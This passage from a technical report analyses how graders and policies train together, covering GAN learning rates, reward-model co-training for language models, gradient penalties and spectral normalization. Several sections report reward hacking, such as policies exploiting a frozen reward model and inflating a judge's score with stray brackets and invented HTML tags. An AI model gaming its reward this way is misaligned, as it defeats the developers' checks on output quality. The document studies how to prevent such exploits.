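| DCGAN, CelebA (faces) | 1/50 | 12.5 | 21.4 |
| DCGAN, CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 1/5 | 36.9 | 37.7 |
| DCGAN, SVHN (house numbers) | 1/10 | 12.5 | 21.4 |
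| DCGAN, LSUN (bedrooms) | 1/10 | 57.5 | 70.4 |
| WGAN-GP, CIFAR-10 | 3 | 24.8 | 29.3 |
| WGAN-GP, LSUN | 3 | 9.5 | 20.5 |
| WGAN-GP, One Billion Word, 4-grams | 3 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| WGAN-GP, One Billion Word, 6-grams | 3 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Separate learning rates scored better than a shared rate in every row of the paper's table, and the shared-rate DCGAN runs on CelebA and LSUN all eventually diverged. In all four DCGAN experiments, the generator's learning rate was 5 to 50 times the grader's, so these results don't show that the grader should learn faster. The paper prints the same scores for CelebA and SVHN.

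Heusel and colleagues argue that this is consistent with their theory. The theory concerns how much the generator's updates disturb the discriminator's learning, which depends on the loss, the architecture, the optimizer and the size of the gradients that reach the generator, as well as the learning rates. They recommend searching for the two rates independently. Separate rates made no visible difference on a third design, BEGAN, which holds the two losses in a fixed relation. The experiments are good evidence for tuning two rates instead of one, though some advantage is to be expected because a search over two rates includes equal rates as a special case.

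Their toy example raises a similar doubt. One player lowers f(x, y) = (1 + x²)(100 − y²) by changing x, and the other raises it by changing y. A rate of 0.01 for both players diverged, while 0.0001 for x and 0.01 for y converged fastest. A short calculation suggests that the two parameters need different rates because their curvatures differ, as they would in ordinary optimization, and that one player chasing the other has little to do with it. Near the solution at (0, 0), the slope is about 200x in the x direction and −2y in the y direction, so the players hardly affect each other. At a rate of 0.01, x becomes x − 2x = −x and flips sign at every step, while y shrinks by 2%.

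### Larger steps or more steps

A developer can also speed up the grader by updating it more often. The original WGAN-GP code updates the discriminator five times per generator update for images and ten times for text. Heusel and colleagues instead updated it once per generator update, at three times the generator's learning rate. Measured as the number of updates multiplied by the relative learning rate, the grader's speed fell from 5 or 10 to 3, so their "two time-scale" version had the slower grader. They compared the runs at equal elapsed time, and fewer discriminator updates leave time for more generator updates, which may explain some of the gain.

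In the small game, thirty grader updates at a rate of 0.1 have the same effect as one at a rate of 3, provided the policy stays fixed meanwhile. They differ when the grader's objective has curvature. For example, the grader from the previous section that fits its slope to quality labels moves toward a best response of ψ = θ. Thirty updates at 0.1 leave about 4% of the gap, because 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04, while one update at 3 overshoots and doubles the gap. Small updates also average out noise. In the small game, thirty updates on separate batches add one-thirtieth of the noise variance of one update thirty times larger, but they require more computation and more labeled data.

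*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses several discriminator steps per policy step. It also clips the reward for each token to a fixed range, so that an extreme score cannot cause a large policy update. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* instead updates its discriminator once for every five policy updates during the first 200 steps, then switches to an adaptive schedule. The stated aim of the first phase is to roughly match the two learning speeds. The discriminator's task may be much easier than the policy's, so updating the discriminator less often may bring their speeds closer together.

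### Language models and graders that train together

*RL Tango* (2025) gives a similar reason for its schedule. Its policy is a 7-billion-parameter model that solves math problems step by step. Its grader, a verifier of about the same size, judges each step and the whole solution in writing, and is rewarded when its final verdict matches an automatic check of the answer. Both models have a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The verifier gets a 40-step warm-up, and the policy gets three updates for each verifier update to compensate for the policy's slower learning. Taken at face value, these settings give τ = 1/3, which in the small game would enlarge the excursion by a factor of only about 1.7.

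After 200 policy updates, the policy averaged 46.1% on five math benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for the same training with answer checks alone. The researchers also froze one model at a time on a simpler task, joining the last letters of words. With the verifier frozen, the policy made no progress for about 20 steps and ended below a policy trained without any verifier. With the policy frozen, the verifier soon stopped improving. These ablations support updating both models, but they do not test the three-to-one schedule.

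*Cooper* updates the policy and the reward model once per training step. The policy's learning rate is 10⁻⁶, but the paper doesn't give the reward model's rate during co-training, so τ is unknown. With a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, a frozen reward model failed at around step 120. Its scores jumped to nearly 1.0 while accuracy on a math benchmark fell from 58% to below 52%. Under co-training, the scores stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept rising. Average accuracy over five benchmarks was 58.0% with co-training, 38.9% with the frozen reward model, and 57.5% with a rule-based answer check.

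It isn't clear why co-training helped. *Cooper* attributes the result to the reward model closing off exploits as the policy finds them. But the reward model's incorrect training examples are correct solutions that an assistant model rewrote to contain errors, not the policy's own high-scoring mistakes. Training on them may still correct the weaknesses the policy exploits, or it may help only by keeping the reward model changing. The run was also short, at about 195 steps (ten passes over 10,000 problems in batches of 512), only about 75 steps past the point where the frozen reward model failed.

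*EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) varied the schedule. One 8-billion-parameter model both answers questions and writes the rubrics for grading the answers, and a smaller frozen model applies the rubrics. Training alternates between K policy updates and K rubric updates. The average score on twelve benchmarks was 67.9% at K = 2, 68.5% at 10, 68.6% at 20, 69.3% at 50 and 68.7% at 100. These differences are small, and the comparison tests only the length of each phase, since both roles always get equal numbers of updates. In the small game, phases of K steps at learning rate η act like alternating single steps of size Kη, and the motion stays bounded only while Kη is below 2. At η = 0.1, the motion stays bounded with phases of 10 steps, but phases of 50 multiply the distance from the center by about 23 per round. *EvoLM* evidently trains far from any such limit.

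Some of its training pairs treat the policy's later responses as better than its earlier ones, so the grader learns from the policy's changes instead of correcting them. In the small game, a policy drifting left would train the grader to prefer outputs even farther left, which would speed up the drift. Improvement therefore depends on the policy already moving in a good direction.

When one network plays both roles, developers can't give each role its own parameters and learning rate, but they can change how often each role trains. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) alternates phases, as *EvoLM* does, while *Sci-CoE* (2026) mixes solving and verifying examples in the same batch, so every update changes both roles. Li and colleagues also tried two separate networks, and the policy's average score was again 69.3%.

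*RL Tango*, *Cooper* and *EvoLM* all use GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts the mean score from each response's score and divides the result by the scores' standard deviation. This division changes how fast the policy moves relative to the grader. If the policy's outputs in the small game scatter around θ with variance 1, their scores have a standard deviation of |ψ|. Dividing by |ψ| keeps the policy moving at the same speed, so it no longer slows down as the grader's slope approaches zero.

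### Brakes on the policy

Developers can also change the relative speed by restraining the policy. *RL Tango*, *Cooper* and *EvoLM* each use a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001. For the small game with scattered outputs, the KL divergence from a starting policy centered on θ₀ is (θ − θ₀)²/2, so a penalty with coefficient β gives

dθ/dt = −ψ − β(θ − θ₀).

The trace is now −β and the determinant τ, so the pair converges for every positive β and τ, which changing the learning rate alone could not achieve. With β = 0.1 and τ = 1, the oscillation shrinks by about 27% per cycle. In the earlier example with τ = 0.01, the same penalty reduces the largest excursion from 5 to about 2.7. With simultaneous discrete steps of size η, β must exceed τη to overcome the outward spiral, so a slower grader can use a weaker penalty. This is one argument for the slow graders used in language-model training.

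The resting point, however, is θ = 0 and ψ = βθ₀. If the policy started at 1 and β = 0.1, the grader comes to rest with a slope of 0.1, which exactly balances the penalty's pull back toward 1. Training is stable and the policy produces the good output, but the grader still scores an output of −100 higher than an output of 0. If the developers freeze this grader and train a fresh policy from 0 with the same penalty, that policy settles at −1. Without the penalty, it moves left forever.

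The penalty's effect also depends on which policy it measures distance from. The algorithm in *Cooper*, as written, resets the reference policy to the current policy before each batch. The penalty therefore has zero gradient at the first step after a reset. After that, it only limits how far the policy moves on that batch and provides none of the damping that a fixed reference does.

Clipping similarly limits how much the policy changes per batch. For each token, the training objective uses the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the policy produced the response. Once that ratio leaves the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε in the direction that training favors, the token contributes no further gradient until the next batch. With ε = 0.2, a token's probability can rise by roughly 20% per batch. Twenty-five such increases raise a probability of 0.001 to about 0.1, so clipping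 delays an exploit but doesn't prevent it.

*RL Tango* also reduces the influence of its grader, the verifier, over time to lower the risk of reward hacking. The weight on the verifier's step-by-step judgments decays from 0.1 to 0.001, and the answer check supplies the rest of the signal. By the end, the policy would gain very little from exploiting the verifier, so the run's stability is weak evidence that the verifier is hard to exploit.

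### Tests of the final grader

Heusel and colleagues evaluated only their generators' output. *RL Tango* tested its final verifier on ProcessBench, a fixed set of math solutions with marked errors. The verifier scored 43.9, while a general-purpose model of the same size scored 32.6. The verifier's score measures its accuracy on solutions that nobody optimized against it.

In *Cooper*, the reward model's accuracy on VerifyBench, another fixed test, stayed around 89.7% throughout co-training. But the frozen reward model that the policy exploited by step 120 had scored 89.4%. A difference of 0.3 points gives no reason to think the co-trained model would resist exploitation longer if frozen.

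Li and colleagues came closest to the needed experiment. They froze the final rubric generator and trained two new policies against it. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 65.2% on the benchmarks, compared with 64.4% when GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 46.9%, compared with 45.7%. The rubrics therefore remained useful for policies that had not been involved in the generator's training. But the experiment measured only task scores and did not search for bad answers that score highly under the rubrics. It also did not include a rubric generator trained without co-training, so it cannot show whether co-training made the rubrics harder to exploit.

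## Penalizing the slope of the grader's score

In the small game, nothing pulls the grader's slope back to zero once the policy reaches the good output. A gradient penalty pulls it back by adding to the grader's loss a term that grows with the slope. The score then stays steep only where that helps the grader separate good outputs from the policy's.

### Where each penalty measures the slope

Let D(x) be the grader's score for an output x. The slope of the score, ∇D(x), is the vector of its derivatives with respect to each coordinate of x, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. The length of this vector is ‖∇D(x)‖.

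One widely used penalty comes from the Wasserstein GAN, or WGAN. Its grader maximizes the gap between the average scores of real and generated images, subject to a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The largest such gap equals the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance by which the generated images would have to move to match the real ones. The original WGAN enforced the limit by clipping every weight to a fixed range. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, found that clipping gave overly simple graders, and gradients that exploded or vanished in deep networks. Their method, WGAN-GP, instead adds the term

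(γ/2) E[(‖∇D(x̂)‖ − 1)²], with x̂ = εx + (1 − ε)x̃.

Here E is an average, x is a real image, x̃ is a generated one, and ε is a random number between 0 and 1, so x̂ lies on the line between the two images. The target slope is 1 because the ideal WGAN grader has that slope almost everywhere along lines between matched real and generated images. The paper's coefficient of 10 corresponds to γ = 20 in this notation.

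Gulrajani and colleagues tested WGAN-GP on 200 randomly drawn network designs. They scored the generated images with the Inception Score, which uses an image classifier to measure how recognizable and varied the images are. With WGAN-GP, 189 designs scored above 5, compared with 42 for the standard GAN loss. They chose the range of designs to demonstrate where their method succeeds, so these counts don't estimate its general success rate.

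Mescheder and colleagues proposed two simpler penalties that pull the slope toward 0:

R₁ = (γ/2) E[‖∇D(x)‖²] over real images,

R₂ = (γ/2) E[‖∇D(x)‖²] over generated images.

They chose 0 because once a policy produces good outputs, the grader should not push it away from them. They proved that GAN training with either penalty converges if it starts near an equilibrium and the learning rates are small enough. The proof assumes that the generator can reproduce the data exactly and that the grader can detect any departure from the data. It also assumes that the equilibrium grader scores everything in a neighborhood of the data at 0, so the guarantee is for convergence to a grader that is flat around the good outputs.

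### One training step

A training step with R₁ uses a batch of real images and a batch from the policy. The program computes the grader's scores, then differentiates each real image's score with respect to its pixels to get the slope ∇D(x). It averages the squared lengths of these slopes, multiplies the average by γ/2 and adds the result to the grader's usual loss. It then differentiates the whole loss with respect to the grader's parameters and updates them.

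The final differentiation requires a second derivative, because the penalty already contains a first derivative. The penalty's gradient is

γ E[∇_ψ∇ₓD(x) · ∇ₓD(x)],

where ∇_ψ∇ₓD(x) is a matrix that gives the effect of each grader parameter on the slope in each pixel. For ten million parameters and a 256 × 256 color image, this matrix would have about two trillion entries. Software never builds it. It computes only the product with the slope, by differentiating through the calculation that produced the slope, which makes each grader update slower. In the small game the slope is −ψ and its derivative with respect to ψ is −1, so the penalty's gradient is simply γψ.

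The policy then takes its own step, using the grader's scores without the penalty. WGAN-GP follows the same procedure but measures slopes at the in-between points. Gulrajani and colleagues also removed batch normalization from the grader because the penalty treats each image separately. Batch normalization rescales each image's features using the rest of the batch, which makes one image's score depend on the others.

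### The damped small game

Both R₁ and R₂ add γψ²/2 to the grader's loss in the small game, because a straight line has the same slope everywhere. The rules become

dθ/dt = −ψ, dψ/dt = τ(θ − γψ).

To solve them, try θ = ae^(λt) and ψ = be^(λt). The policy's rule gives b = −λa. Substituting this into the grader's rule and dividing by a gives

λ² + τγλ + τ = 0.

The two roots have sum −τγ and product τ, so both have negative real parts for every positive γ and τ. The pair therefore always converges to θ = ψ = 0. Mescheder and colleagues proved the case τ = 1 for the Dirac-GAN.

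Engineers write the equation for a damped spring as λ² + 2ζωλ + ω² = 0, where ω is the frequency without damping and ζ is the damping ratio. Here ω = √τ and

ζ = γ√τ/2.

The policy and grader oscillate with shrinking swings when ζ is below 1, and approach the resting point without oscillating when ζ is 1 or above. With γ = 0.2 and τ = 1, ζ is 0.1 and each cycle shrinks the swing by about 47%. With the same γ and τ = 100, ζ is 1, and a policy that starts at θ = 1 with a flat grader comes within 0.01 of the good output by t = 0.66, without overshooting. A faster grader therefore makes a given penalty more effective, though it could not make the game converge without a penalty.

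Too strong a penalty slows the policy. At τ = 1, the policy takes about 7 units of time to come within 0.01 of the good output if γ = 2, but about 92 if γ = 20. With γ = 20, the grader's slope stays near θ/20, so it pushes the policy only weakly.

With simultaneous steps of size η, γ must exceed η to overcome the outward spiral and stay below 2/(ητ) + η/2 to keep the grader from overshooting. At η = 0.1, γ can be between 0.1 and about 20 for τ = 1, but only between 0.1 and 0.25 for τ = 100. With τ = 100 and γ = 0.2, the pair happens to land exactly on (0, 0) after two steps, but with γ = 0.3 it diverges.

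### Pulling the slope toward 1

For WGAN-GP, the penalty in the small game is γ(|ψ| − 1)²/2. While ψ is positive, the grader follows

dψ/dt = τ[θ − γ(ψ − 1)].

At θ = 0, this rule pushes a small positive slope toward 1, and the same rule with its signs reversed pushes a small negative slope toward −1. The push does not shrink near the equilibrium at (0, 0). With γ = 20, τ = 1 and η = 0.01, every step there changes ψ by about 0.2. Mescheder and colleagues use this argument to prove that WGAN-GP does not converge to the equilibrium of the Dirac-GAN when the learning rate and the number of grader updates per policy update are fixed.

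In the small game with τ = 1 and γ = 1, the policy and grader enter a permanent cycle, with θ swinging between about −1.39 and 1.39. At the standard γ = 20, ψ stays close to 1 + θ/20. A policy that starts at θ = 1 passes the good output at almost full speed and slows only as it nears θ = −20, where ψ reaches 0. The grader would have to make ψ negative to bring the policy back, but the penalty keeps ψ from crossing 0, so training settles smoothly on a bad output and a flat grader. A little noise could push ψ below 0, and the policy would then move to θ = +20.

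A neural grader can reverse its slope in one region without flattening it everywhere, so this outcome may occur only when the grader is a straight line. Mescheder and colleagues acknowledge that WGAN-GP has worked well in practice and say it might converge if the grader were always trained to its best response. Training it that way would solve the problem here, because the best response has a negative ψ as soon as θ is negative.

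*On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) penalizes only slopes above 1, and reports that this makes training more stable and less sensitive to the penalty's strength. Gulrajani and colleagues found the two-sided version, which also penalizes slopes below 1, slightly better in early trials, but did not investigate the difference fully. In the small game with τ = 1, the grader's slope peaks at exactly 1 on the circle that starts at θ = 1, so the one-sided penalty never acts and the pair keeps circling.

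### What damping costs in image models

Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, tested R₁ on BigGAN, then the largest GAN. Without it, training on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, eventually collapsed. R₁ at γ = 10 prevented the collapse but cut the Inception Score by 45%. At γ = 1, the weakest setting that still prevented sudden collapse, the score fell by 20%. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and penalties on the size of the weights had similar effects. The researchers let training collapse and kept a model saved beforehand.

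Brock and colleagues also found that the grader classified more than 98% of its training images correctly, but only 50–55% of held-out images, about the same as guessing. Regularization made no difference. A grader that has memorized its real images can still guide a generator, which they considered its proper job. But it would be useless for judging quality, because it could not recognize a new good image. On a much larger dataset of 292 million images, the same kind of model stayed stable for hundreds of thousands of steps without heavy regularization, so some of the instability may come from having too little data.

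More recent results suggest that damping need not have such large drawbacks. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) combined R₁ and R₂ with a loss that scores each generated image relative to a real one, as the small game does. They first trained a small network on StackedMNIST, a dataset with 1,000 kinds of image.

| Loss and penalty | Kinds of image produced | KL divergence from even coverage |
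|---|---|---|
| Standard loss, R₁ only | diverged | diverged |
| Relative loss, R₁ only | diverged | diverged |
| Standard loss, R₁ and R₂ | 693 | 0.927 |
| Relative loss, R₁ and R₂ | 1,000 | 0.078 |

With R₁ alone, training failed at every value of γ tried, from 0.1 to 100, and the grader's slope exploded on generated images. The convergence theorem holds with R₁ alone, but only near the equilibrium, where real and generated images coincide. Early in training they are far apart, so a powerful grader can be flat at every real image and extremely steep at the generated ones. R₁ misses this because it measures the slope only at real images, so R₂ is needed to measure it at generated ones.

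The full-size model, R3GAN, reached an FID of 2.75 on 256 × 256 faces, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2, an earlier GAN that relied on many special techniques. On 64 × 64 ImageNet it reached 2.09, compared with 4.06 for a deeper version of BigGAN. The penalties account for only part of this improvement. In shorter runs on faces, Huang and colleagues started with a stripped-down StyleGAN2 that trained stably with R₁ alone and had an FID of 12.46. Adding the new loss and R₂ lowered the FID to 11.65, and switching to a modern architecture lowered it to 7.05. They argue that the stable loss made the new architecture possible. They did not test R3GAN on ImageNet at higher resolutions or measure whether a new generator could fool its final grader.

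### Smooth rewards in imitation learning

In adversarial imitation, where the policy usually learns by reinforcement learning, the grader's slope matters less directly than in a GAN. But if the score jumps between two nearly identical actions, a small change in the policy can cause a large change in its reward.

In *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020) studied policies that learn partly from stored past behavior. They concluded that forcing the learned reward to be locally Lipschitz, meaning its slope is bounded around each point, is a "sine qua non" for good performance. They also reported that consistently satisfying this constraint strongly improved imitation.

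An explicit penalty may not always be necessary. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated control tasks and tried seven ways to regularize the grader. Explicit regularization mattered only on tasks at least as hard as making a humanoid walk, and agents achieved excellent results on the easier ones without it. Spectral normalization, a hard bound on the slope, was the best method overall. But dropout and weight decay, which shrinks the grader's weights, often performed about as well as methods designed for adversarial training, such as gradient penalties.

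The two studies may be compatible. A small network trained slowly may produce a smooth enough reward without a penalty. If so, Blondé and colleagues would be right about smoothness even where no explicit regularizer is needed. The small game also suggests why weight decay can replace a gradient penalty, since the grader's only weight there is its slope and the two are therefore the same term.

Orsini and colleagues found a strong interaction between the type of regularization and the grader's learning rate, and recommend tuning them together. The best learning rate for the grader could be 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. In the small game, damping depends on γ√τ, so reducing τ from 1 to 1/100 raises the penalty needed for ζ = 1 from 2 to 20. A penalty tuned at one learning rate may therefore be far too weak at another. They measured performance by the policy's reward from the environment,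 averaged over training, which is little evidence of how well the grader would work once frozen.

### Penalties on the policy's own gradient

Some methods with a similar name penalize a different slope. The penalties above limit how fast the score changes as the *output* changes, and they alter the grader. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead limit how fast the average score changes as the *policy's parameters* change. If φ stands for those parameters and J(φ) for the policy's average score, the policy maximizes

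J(φ) − (γ/2)‖∇J(φ)‖².

The grader stays fixed, so this is not co-training.

In the small game, J = −ψθ has derivative −ψ with respect to θ, so this penalty is γψ²/2, the same expression as before. Applying it to the grader made the game converge, but applying it to the policy has no effect, because the policy controls only θ, which does not appear in the penalty. It can affect the policy only if the score curves, so that the slope is steeper for some policies than for others.

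Ackermann and colleagues avoid computing second derivatives by computing the policy's gradient, moving the parameters slightly along it, and computing the gradient again on the same responses. The difference between the two gradients indicates which direction reduces the steepness. In their math experiments, this increased the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating responses.

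Their argument is that exploits tend to be sharp peaks in the score. Suppose the true quality of an output changes by at most L per unit of distance. If two outputs are within δ of each other, their true qualities differ by at most Lδ, so a grader whose scores for them differ by more than some larger number K must be wrong about the pair. Let P be the probability that two of the policy's outputs form such a pair. The grader's loss on the policy's outputs then exceeds the best possible loss by at least

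2(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² P.

A flatter peak lowers P and therefore this bound. The argument assumes that outputs are continuous, which text is not. A sharp peak implies an inaccurate grader, but a flat peak does not imply an accurate one.

The method nevertheless worked well on language models, as these results for models from the Qwen 2.5 family show.

| Task and source of reward | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty on the policy |
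|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, reward model (3B, win rate) | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Grade-school math, rule-based check (1.5B, accuracy) | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Grade-school math, language-model judge (1.5B, accuracy) | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The judge was a small language model that received the correct answer along with the policy's response. In runs without a penalty, policies learned to raise its score with stray brackets and invented HTML tags. For a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, the gradient's size began to rise as the exploitation began, so it may be a useful warning sign. The judge was identical in all three columns of the last row, so the gradient penalty steered the policy away from the judge's errors without fixing them. The policy trained without a penalty shows how exploitable the judge remained. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that if a grader has a flat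 region of wrongly high scores, their method could steer the policy into it, and the gradient's size would not reveal the problem.

They found a related benefit from periodically resetting the reference policy in a KL penalty. On a summarization task, resetting raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter model from 62.2% to 78.1%. The gradient shrank substantially only when training continued after the reward had stopped rising. *Cooper*, which resets its reference before every batch, probably gains little from this effect.

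### Away from the sampled points

A penalty on the grader's slope does not correct a parameter that has no effect on the slope at any measured point, as the formula for the penalty's gradient shows. *Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2018) raises this objection to WGAN-GP, whose penalty leaves large parts of the space unexamined. Even where the penalty applies, it is a soft limit, so the slope can exceed the target. In the small game at γ = 20, a policy held at θ = 10 would lead the WGAN-GP grader to a slope of 1.5, which is 50% above the target. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Training Wasserstein GANs without gradient penalties*, report that standard methods failed to enforce the Lipschitz constraint in their experiments.

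A zero slope at the good output does not show whether the grader gives that output its highest score. If the score in the small game is −ψx² instead of −ψx, its slope is −2ψx, which is 0 at the good output for every ψ. The good output gets the highest score when ψ = 1, the same score as every other output when ψ = 0, and the lowest score when ψ = −1. R₁ is zero in all three cases. If the policy outputs exactly 0, R₂ and the margin between the good output and the policy's output are also zero, so neither the loss nor the penalty distinguishes the three graders. But if each grader is frozen and a new policy is trained from θ = 1, the policy moves to the good output under the first grader, stays at 1 under the second, and moves ever farther from the good output under the third.

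Ordinary co-training happens to find the useful grader here. Starting from θ = 1, ψ = 0 and τ = 1, with no penalty, the policy settles at 0 and the grader at ψ ≈ 0.71. The grader learned from the bad outputs that the policy produced on its way to 0, and the new shape lets it keep what it learned. R₁ leaves this result unchanged. R₂ at γ = 10 reduces the final ψ to about 0.025, so the grader still peaks in the right place but pushes a new policy only 1/28 as strongly. A slope penalty therefore does not necessarily leave a useless grader. However, this result is mostly due to choosing a curve whose only possible peak is at the good output, and nobody knows how to choose such a curve for summaries or photographs.

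A more flexible grader could also have the defect described earlier, a bonus of 1,000 for outputs above 50. If all real and generated outputs lie between −1 and 1, so do all the points between them, and R₁, R₂ and WGAN-GP never measure the slope near the defect. The score must rise by an average of about 20 per unit over the distance of about 50 from the good output to the bonus. Limiting the slope to 1 everywhere would cap the gain at about 50, but a penalty at sampled points cannot guarantee that limit, which is why to build hard bounds into the network itself.

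## Spectral normalization and other hard bounds on the grader

A hard bound on the weights limits the grader's slope everywhere, including at outputs that no policy has produced yet. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known way to impose such a bound in GANs.

### Dividing each layer by its largest stretch

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W and then applies a simple function such as ReLU. The multiplication stretches some directions more than others. The largest stretch,

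s(W) = max ‖Wh‖/‖h‖,

is the matrix's largest singular value, also called its spectral norm. Spectral normalization replaces W with W/s(W), so that no layer can stretch any direction by a factor above 1.

Two inputs a distance d apart are at most s(W₁)d apart after the first matrix. ReLU never moves two points farther apart, and the next matrix multiplies the distance by at most s(W₂). The whole network's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most the product s(W₁)s(W₂)⋯, which is 1 when every factor is 1.

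Computing s(W) exactly at every training step would be slow, so Miyato and colleagues estimate it by power iteration. The method starts with a random vector u of length 1. One round computes Wᵀu and rescales it to length 1 to get v, then computes Wv and rescales that to get a new u. The estimate is uᵀWv. Each round strengthens the most-stretched direction relative to the others.

For example, take a grader with two inputs and two layers,

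W₁ = [ 4  0 ; 0  1 ], W₂ = [ 1  4 ],

where the semicolon separates rows. For W₁, starting from equal coordinates, the estimate is 3.89 after one round and 3.9995 after two, and the true value is 4. In practice one round per training step is enough, because the weights change little between steps and each round can start from the previous u. The estimate can never exceed the true value, so the normalized matrix can slightly exceed 1. In the GAN experiments, the spectral norms mostly stayed between 1 and 1.05.

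The second layer's spectral norm is √17 ≈ 4.12, which gives the example network a bound of about 16.5. The network's score, 4·max(0, x₁) + 4·max(0, x₂), has a maximum slope of √32 ≈ 5.66. The bound is 2.9 times too high because the coordinate that the first layer stretches most is the one that the second layer weights least. After normalization, the bound is 1 and the true constant is only 0.34. The gap compounds with depth, so if ten pairs of layers each had the same gap, the bound would be about 44,000 times too high.

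### Clipping and orthogonal weights

If weight clipping keeps every weight between −c and c, the spectral norm of an m × n matrix is at most c√(mn), so the bound grows with the layer's size. With c = 0.01, the bound is 0.64 for a 64 × 64 layer and 5.12 for a 512 × 512 layer. Over seven layers, the product of these bounds is about 0.04 for the smaller size and 92,000 for the larger, which helps explain why gradients can both vanish and explode in clipped graders.

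Clipping also favors simple graders. A clipped matrix can stretch an input by the largest possible factor only when every weight is at the limit and every row is a copy of the first or its negative. Such a layer responds to a single feature. Miyato and colleagues found that the singular values of clipped graders were concentrated in a few directions, while those of spectrally normalized graders were spread more broadly.

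Orthonormal regularization penalizes ‖WᵀW − I‖², which pushes all singular values toward 1. The product of the layers' norms then bounds the grader's Lipschitz constant much more tightly, since no layer shrinks what the previous one stretched. But the penalty also prevents the grader from reducing the weight of features that don't help. When Miyato and colleagues widened the grader's last layers, performance dropped with orthonormal regularization but not with spectral normalization.

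They compared the methods on two sets of small photographs, using the best of six optimizer settings for each. The table gives the FID, where lower is better.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight clipping | 42.6 | 64.2 |
| Gradient penalty (WGAN-GP) | 40.2 | 55.1 |
| Orthonormal regularization | 29.0 | 46.7 |
| Spectral normalization | 29.3 | 53.1 |

Orthonormal regularization was slightly ahead here, but spectral normalization did better with larger networks and a different loss, scoring 21.7 against 23.8 on CIFAR-10 and 40.1 against 42.4 on STL-10 (lower is better). It also worked at high learning rates where WGAN-GP failed. On ImageNet, training without normalization collapsed at the start. Orthonormal regularization stopped improving after about 20,000 steps, while spectral normalization kept improving.

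### A bound is not a brake

The grader in the small game has one weight, ψ. Spectral normalization would divide ψ by its absolute value and leave only its sign, so the closest match is a version that divides only when the absolute value exceeds 1. This keeps ψ between −1 and 1.

Suppose τ = 1 and the pair starts at θ = 0, ψ = 0.5. The path is a circle of radius 0.5, so ψ never reaches the bound. The policy swings between −0.5 and 0.5 forever, as it would with no bound. A gradient penalty that pulls the slope toward 0 would shrink the circle.

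The bound does help when the motion is large. From θ = 3 and ψ = 0, ψ rises to 1 and stays there while the policy moves left at constant speed. When θ reaches 0, ψ begins to fall, and the pair joins the circle of radius 1. The bound thus cuts the policy's swing from 3 to 1, but no further. With simultaneous steps of 0.1, the path that started at radius 0.5 spirals outward and meets the bound after about 150 steps. Instead of diverging, θ then keeps swinging to about 1.1 on either side of 0. Mescheder and colleagues similarly found that the Wasserstein GAN, whose grader has a Lipschitz limit, does not converge on their version of the game.

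### Why normalized graders train better

If a bound on the grader doesn't damp the cycling between policy and grader, something else must explain why it works with real GANs. *Why Spectral Normalization Stabilizes GANs* (Lin, Sekar and Fanti, 2020) attributes much of the success to the size of the grader's gradients.

Their result on exploding gradients concerns the slope with respect to the grader's own weights, which determines the size of its updates. For a ReLU grader with k layers, each with a spectral norm of at most 1, the norm of the gradient of the score with respect to all the weights is at most √k‖x‖. Limiting the slope with respect to the input would not guarantee this, because multiplying one layer by 100 and dividing another by 100 leaves every score unchanged but makes some weight gradients 100 times larger. On handwritten digits, some layers of an unnormalized grader had extremely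 large gradients throughout training, while a normalized grader's gradients stayed within the bound.

Gradients vanish when weights are so small that signals fade from layer to layer, or so large that the loss function saturates. A classic remedy is to initialize the weights randomly with variance 1/n, where n is the number of inputs to each unit, so that signals keep roughly the same size. Lin, Sekar and Fanti proved that dividing a random matrix by its spectral norm limits the variance of its entries to at most 1 over the larger of its dimensions. For Gaussian weights, the variance is not much smaller than this limit. In their experiments, the limit held throughout training, whereas the classic remedy sets the variance only at the start.

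They tested this explanation using a quirk of the standard method. A convolutional layer applies one small set of weights at every position in an image. Miyato and colleagues reshape those weights into a matrix and divide them by the matrix's spectral norm, which is smaller than the spectral norm of the full layer. A strict version divides by the full layer's norm instead, which guarantees that the layer's slope is at most 1. On CIFAR-10, the strict version produced vanishing gradients and worse images. Multiplying its normalized weights by 1.75 brought its gradients and image scores close to those of the standard version, but in an eight-layer grader that factor weakens the guarantee by raising the layer-product bound from 1 to about 88.

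A revised method with better-scaled weights lowered the FID from 31.4 to 26.9 on CIFAR-10 and from 75.1 to 69.0 on ImageNet. This supports the gradient explanation, although Lin, Sekar and Fanti caution that other causes may contribute.

### Critics in reinforcement learning

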